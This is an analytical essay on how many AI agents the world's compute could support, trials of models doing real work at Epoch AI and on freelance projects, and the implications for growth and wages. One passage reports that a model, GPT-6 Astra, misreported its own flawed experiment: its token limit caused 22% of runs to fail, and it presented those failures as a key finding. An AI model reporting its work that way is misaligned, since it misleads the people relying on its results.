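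For comparison, the 2025 estimate can be scaled up to those Blackwell chips. They had about 8 million H100-equivalents of computing power, 17 times what OpenAI was using for inference, so at the same ratio they would support about 120 million workers, which falls in the table's middle row. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use METR's token counts and only their hardware estimates are independent. The table also assumes that Kimi K2.6 could do the work with as many tokens as GPT-5. A model as expensive to run as GPT-5.5 would produce about a quarter as many tokens.

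Epoch AI estimates that Meta uses 1 million output tokens a day for each of its 85,000 employees. By METR's measure, the company's total use equals the token output of 11,000 to 106,000 digital workers. But tokens measure effort, so whether Meta got that much extra work done depends on how many of them went into something its staff could use.

### What can one session do?

Li calculates full-time equivalents from hours of operation, without accounting for speed. At 35 tokens per second, the minimum in Epoch AI's supply calculation, a session generates 126,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do work that takes a person an hour, so a session would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. An agent running all week would replace between 0.5 and 5 full-time workers. On this basis, 30 to 170 million agents could do the work of 16 to 900 million people, on tasks within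 their ability. Newer models may generate tokens faster or need fewer of them, so this is only a rough guide to how much accounting for speed could change the hours-based figure.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, gives separate figures for the number of copies and their speed. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. Those copies would produce as many words per second as 50 million copies at human speed. The extra speed is more useful when each step depends on the one before, and less useful when a copy has to wait for an experiment or a person.

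Whether the output is good enough matters more than any of this. In February 2026 Ho tried to automate his own job at Epoch AI, and the models failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger trial in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's regular work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief*, each model got roughly the context of a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account, and made one attempt without human help. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* says the graders assessed the work by hand against Epoch's own standards.

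Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The models did well on coding and data analysis and worse where they had to use judgment. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

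A score of 65% does not mean that the models saved 65% of the work, because Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a human had produced it. But they had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI can already do makes the test understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

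*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that led its general capabilities index. This is a small test at one research organization, but unlike token counts, it measures something close to what "worker" implies.

Results on freelance work are similar, but show a clearer trend. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. Some of the gain may come from better software around the models.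 Stronger models have appeared since Fable 5.

Failed attempts also use capacity. If each attempt had an independent 15.8% chance of success, it would take about six attempts on average to get an acceptable result, and someone would have to recognize it. But a model that fails a project once will often fail it again, so more attempts may not help.

Human review could also become a limit. Suppose a person needs six minutes to review what an agent does in one hour. Then 140 million full-time equivalents of agent work would need 14 million full-time reviewers. If review took half an hour, it would need 70 million. The chips could run all the agents in either case, but the slower review would save much less human labor.

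### Will the first expert-level workers be scarce?

Models can often do harder tasks if they spend more compute on each one, for instance by writing longer chains of reasoning. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that this could make the first AI systems to match top human experts very expensive to run. Earlier estimates suggested that the compute used to train such a system could run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

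Greenblatt's example starts with OpenAI's compute spending of about $5 billion a year, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. If a top human expert costs $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much for the same work, that budget would cover 5,000 AI experts at any moment. Since they can work about four hours for every hour a human works, they would be equivalent to 20,000 human experts.

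The spending assumption has been fairly accurate so far. Tripling $5 billion each year for two years gives $45 billion, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The tenfold cost is an illustrative guess, but Li's results show a milder version of the pattern, since the chips that could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents could run only 30 to 60 million copies of Fable 5.

Greenblatt thinks the scarcity might last three months or less. GPT-4o mini was roughly 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 after about a year and a half, or about 20-fold a year. Greenblatt calls this an unusually striking case, but expects AI-assisted research to make later improvements faster. If the cost fell 50-fold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in 12 months. How long the scarcity lasts depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*,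 finds early evidence that it cannot yet automate such research.

One commenter replied that if the scarcity lasted only three months, the strategic outcome would be much the same. Greenblatt disagreed, because once costs fall, the budget that first bought expert-level AI could buy AI well above that level. Another commenter thought that counting "human equivalents" is a fine simplification for many purposes, but can mislead when an AI system is much better at some things than at others. A single number would not show, for example, that a system is 10% better than people at conceptual work and ten times better at work it can do in parallel. Greenblatt accepted that the number varies by field, but thinks it still works as a lower bound if the system is at least as good as experts at everything. Current models are not, so a single count for them can be too high for one job and too low for another.

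### One company's chips or the world's?

Many early estimates counted only the chips that had trained the model, on the assumption that its developer would switch them to running copies of it. Some people defend this limit because competitors would want the remaining chips for their own models, and because a government worried about theft might not let the developer run the model on anyone else's hardware.

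The objection is that a company could rent more chips. If its AI could do any remote job, it would earn more from each chip than other customers could, so it could outbid them and use the income to rent still more. Two companies with such systems would bid against each other, but the chips would run AI workers whichever company won. A leak of the model's parameters would have the same effect without any bidding, because anyone with suitable hardware could run copies.

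At the 2025 estimate's ratio of workers to chips, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run about 290 million AI workers, compared with 7 million for OpenAI's inference chips.

The objection seems right for anything beyond the first months. A single developer's capacity is a fair starting point for the period just after a breakthrough, because cloud contracts take time to expire and rivals would not give up their own chips at once. For the effect on the economy over several years, it is better to count all the world's chips, minus the share used for training and research. One developer's capacity would stay relevant for longer mainly if a government strictly controlled the model.

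## Is that enough to automate most work?

The world's chips could run tens of millions of AI agents, perhaps billions. Between 2023 and 2025, three researchers at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, studied whether that is enough to take over most of the economy's work. They expected AI to automate most work eventually and economic growth to speed up enormously as a result, but they thought the world was still far short of the chips this would need. In 2025 the three left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they now have a commercial interest in the answer.

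### Workers that a factory can make

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. They mainly argue that human populations grow slowly, but an economy with AI that can replace human workers can turn its output into more workers by buying chips.

In their simplest model, technology stands still and output depends on labor, both human and AI, and on capital such as machines and buildings. If society saves a share s of its output and an extra AI worker costs c, growth exceeds 30% a year when:

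c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 FLOP/s, and put the cost of a worker at $15,000. Under these assumptions, the economy has to save only 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries. The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation.

| Computing rate of one brain | Cost of one AI worker | Saving rate needed |
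| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^14 FLOP/s | $1,500 | 4% |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $15,000 | 20% |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | $150,000 | 100% |

The $15,000 also looks too low. It comes from dividing three years of an H100's costs by three years of its output, which gives the price of a worker for one year. The relevant price in the model is that of adding a worker to the stock. An H100 costs about $30,000 and does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so $30,000 per worker is a better figure, which raises the required saving rate to 32%. Some East Asian countries have saved more than that, and falling chip prices would lower the required rate.

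The case is stronger if AI workers also produce new ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so doubling all inputs then more than doubles output. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of broad automation and explosive growth by 2100 at only about even, mainly because of possible regulation and production bottlenecks.

In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett applied the brain comparison to the chips that existed in 2023. He estimated that the world's AI hardware could do at most 10^22 FLOP/s, enough for 10 million workers, compared with a human workforce of about 3 billion. He used the H100's fastest advertised rate; at 16-bit precision, the figure would have been about 2.5 million. So even if someone had released the software for human-level AI that year, explosive growth within four years would have been very unlikely. The same method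 gives about 31 million workers on the chips sold by mid-2026.

### The GATE model

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) combines AI development and economic growth in one simulation. An imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides computing power between training and inference. GATE measures computing power in "effective" FLOP, so each operation counts for more as algorithms improve.

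Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE ranks all the tasks in the economy by difficulty. Once the largest training run passes a threshold, each further tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. As an illustration, if the threshold were 10^30 effective FLOP and full automation took 10^36, a run of 10^33 would automate half of the tasks that remained at the threshold.

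Inference supplies the labor:

digital workers on a task = inference compute assigned to it ÷ compute that one worker needs

Harder tasks need more compute per worker. Extra inference can also let a model do tasks somewhat beyond its training, but if the largest training run is ten times too small for a task, each worker on that task needs 10 to 100 times as much compute. GATE's planner therefore has to choose between training a better model and running more copies of the current one. Tasks in GATE are also poor substitutes for each other, so the tasks AI can't do limit the output of the whole economy.

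GATE is more useful for seeing how these choices interact than for predicting dates. It puts all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, with no distinction between plumbing and accounting. Its basic version also assumes that the planner knows exactly what AI investment will return. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that GATE "dubiously" finds it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI right away, more than 25 times what the world spent on AI chips and data centers in 2026.

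### Broad automation or research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from automating work across the economy rather than from scientific research. If research were the main source, a fairly small number of excellent AI researchers might be enough to transform the economy. US labor productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They estimate that private research and development accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research for about the same, which together is only about a fifth of the total. The United States also spends about 20 times more on labor in general than on research labor.

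They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, and for only one of the five most important. The rest involve work like handling samples, running equipment and directing studies. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

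The growth figures are good evidence about how research contributed when researchers were scarce, but weaker evidence about an economy with a hundred times as many. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone could add a few percentage points to yearly growth, which would more than double it in most rich countries.

### When would the chips match human brains?

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years for AI to automate all remote work, the part of work that people can do through a computer. He gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten years.

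He expects AI's efficiency advantage to shrink as it takes on tasks that human brains do well. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at agentic work such as online research. So he expects that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute as the brains of the people it replaces. His milestone is when the world's AI inference compute exceeds that of all human brains.

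If chip prices keep falling at the recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3×10^20 operations in 20 years, roughly 100 times what it buys with an H100 that runs for three years. Erdil combines this with spending of $10 trillion a year, which he calls generous:

3×10^20 FLOP per dollar × $10^13 per year ÷ 3.15×10^7 seconds per year ≈ 10^26 FLOP/s

Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 8×10^24 FLOP/s, so the chips would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips came to about 4×10^21 FLOP/s, or 1/2,000 of the total for human brains. Erdil thought compute would be sufficient only after about two decades.

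On recent trends, the gap would close much sooner. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, a 2,000-fold gap would close in 6.4 years, and the chips would match the brains in 2031. Erdil expects slower growth because growth this fast rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dot-com boom. Nvidia's revenue had already stopped growing exponentially and had risen by a steady amount each quarter since early 2023. The chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, an H100 for every person on Earth would cost $240 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly output.

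Chip production also limits how fast compute can grow. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel breaks the about threefold annual growth in AI companies' compute into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from AI taking production capacity away from phones and other devices. The last factor runs out around the end of 2027, when AI will already use 86% of the capacity of a leading production process. The other two give 1.7-fold growth a year. Erdil's calculation implies almost exactly the same average growth over 20 years.

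The table starts from the 2×10^22 FLOP/s of chips sold by the end of 2025, and counts all of them.

| Growth of the stock per year | Matches all human brains | Reaches 10^26 FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3-fold | Around the start of 2031 | 2033 |
| 2.5-fold | 2032 | 2035 |
| 2.5-fold through 2027, then 1.7-fold | Late 2035 | 2040 |

If only half the chips do inference, each date is 7 to 16 months later. The third row seems the most plausible unless AI itself speeds up chip production, and it still reaches 10^26 FLOP/s about five years earlier than Erdil's calculation does.

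The brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a study of wages and growth after human-level AI, gives 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s in one passage and 10^15 to 10^18 in another. Because compute grows exponentially, the date is fairly insensitive to the estimate. Raising the estimate tenfold delays the date by about two and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or by more than four years at 1.7-fold. A larger problem is that nobody knows whether AI needs as much computation as a brain does, and the answer probably varies a lot by task.

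Barnett has generally expected faster progress than Erdil. In 2023, Barnett's median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2045. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a second-hand account of a debate between the two, Barnett later expected substantial AI-driven growth within 10 to 15 years, and Erdil expected it in 30 to 35 years or more. Erdil's longer estimate is consistent with his estimate of 20 years for remote work, which he expects AI to automate first.

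### Could a smaller workforce be enough?

Critics of Erdil reply that AI doesn't have to match every human brain to matter. A company with limited chips could run fewer copies at higher speed, or use more compute to make each one smarter, and put them to work where labor is most valuable, such as in AI research. A reader commenting on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* noted that Barnett's 10 million AI workers would outnumber the world's machine-learning researchers, who numbered at most 300,000. If those AI workers found better algorithms, the same chips could run more and better workers.

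Erdil answers that AI research also needs experiments, which use chips, so adding researchers without adding chips would help less and less. Erdil and Barnett point out that labor and capital are hard to substitute for each other in US manufacturing, and that if substitution were similarly hard in AI research, such a feedback loop would stop before it made algorithms ten times more efficient. But they know of no good estimate for AI research itself. This is probably the weakest part of the case for long timelines. Erdil calls his arguments here "not very strong" and gives a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in compute.

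The opposite objection is that even an enormous number of chips can't do most jobs. Most of the world's work has a physical component, and remote jobs account for 46% of US wages. Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for partial automation that gives a sense of what remote work alone could do. If a fraction f of tasks stays with humans, AI labor on the others is practically unlimited, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of:

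f^((1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how badly tasks substitute for each other. With ρ at −1, a plausible value, automating 90% of tasks would raise output 100-fold, while automating 46% would raise it only 3.4-fold. If the 3.4-fold increase took ten years, growth would average about 13% a year, several times faster than today but well short of explosive.

Robots could do some of the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of around $100,000 for an industrial robot, several times the cost of the chips for one AI worker. Some work, such as testing a new drug in patients, takes time regardless of who does it.

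### Is revenue per chip still flat?

In April 2025, Erdil estimated that AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to the world's average output per person. The figure had not grown since the release of ChatGPT, although the models had become far more capable. Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy, and said a decrease by 2030 wouldn't surprise him.

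His estimate divided the whole industry's revenue by the world's AI chips, but many of those chips do work that AI companies don't sell. Comparing one company's revenue with the chips it uses is better. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. If it grew at a constant percentage rate between those dates, it was about $19 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

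Epoch's chip estimates for each company stop at the end of 2025, so the 2026 rows use Patel's assumption that compute triples in a year. The last row uses his revenue forecast.

| Company and date | Annualized revenue | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | $19 billion | 1.7 million | $11,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | $9 billion | 1.2 million | $7,600 |
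| Anthropic, March 2026 | Over $27 billion | 1.6 million | Over $17,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Over $40 billion | 3.6 million | About $11,000 |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | $100–150 billion | 3.6 million | $28,000–42,000 |

Erdil's claim was right about 2025 and, so far, about OpenAI, but it seems to have failed for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute has risen steeply, so its compute may have grown more than threefold, but even fivefold growth would leave $17,000 to $25,000 per chip at the end of the year. Part of the increase comes from higher prices relative to costs. Patel estimates Anthropic's margins at 40% in 2025 and probably above 80% in 2026 for running its Fable models.

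Flat revenue per chip is weak evidence that AI is no more productive than an average person. When AI companies compete, their prices tend to fall towards the cost of the chips, and customers keep most of the benefit.

### Will anyone buy that much labor?

Li and Bye also calculated how much revenue agents running on the chips shipped through 2027 might generate. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading AI companies' revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Either demand will have to grow even faster, or prices will fall and some of the agents will go unused.

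Erdil estimates the world's wages for remote work at about $20 trillion a year. Revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would be 13% to 27% of that, which is a very large share to reach by 2027 with models that still fail most freelance projects. Revenue could also come from work that nobody does today because it costs too much. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, the cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, while the share of GDP spent on computers rose. This is a decent reason to expect demand to catch up eventually, but not necessarily by 2027, so a temporary glut seems quite possible.

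### What scarce chips mean for wages

Patel expects a shortage of chips if AI gets good enough. An H100 that could do a software engineer's job would be worth over $250,000 a year at current salaries, 15 times what it rents for. AI companies would bid up the price of chips, and less valuable uses, such as generating short videos, would become unaffordable. He thinks the shortage would last until production could expand much faster, perhaps with the help of robots.

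Readers objected that Patel was confusing value with price. Millions of AI engineers would lower the value of engineering work, and competition between AI companies would limit what they could charge for it. Patel replied to the first point that skilled immigration doesn't generally lower wages in the long run, though he admitted that this supply shock may be too large and sudden for the comparison to hold. Immigrants also spend their wages where they live, unlike AI workers.

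Restrepo argues that once AI can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If one H100 could do the job, the most an employer would pay is about $17,000 a year at the current rent, or $250,000 at Patel's price. High chip prices would therefore protect wages until those prices fell.

Scarce compute would also make the transition smoother. When compute is scarce, companies automate a task only once human labor costs more than the chips, so workers move to other tasks gradually and total wages rise. If chips are plentiful and algorithms are the bottleneck, companies automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers with no other task to move to then take a sudden pay cut.

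In Restrepo's model, labor's share of income falls towards zero in the long run, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't. The share can't exceed human brains' share of the total computing power of brains and chips. With 10^26 FLOP/s of chips and 10^15 per brain, the limit is about 7%. With 10^18 per brain it is 99%, so uncertainty about the brain's computing power matters far more for this limit than for the date.

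People can still earn a good income from a small share of a much larger economy. Restrepo shows that total wages would not fall below their level before human-level AI, since people could always keep working with each other as they did before. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI also competes with people for land and energy, total wages could fall.
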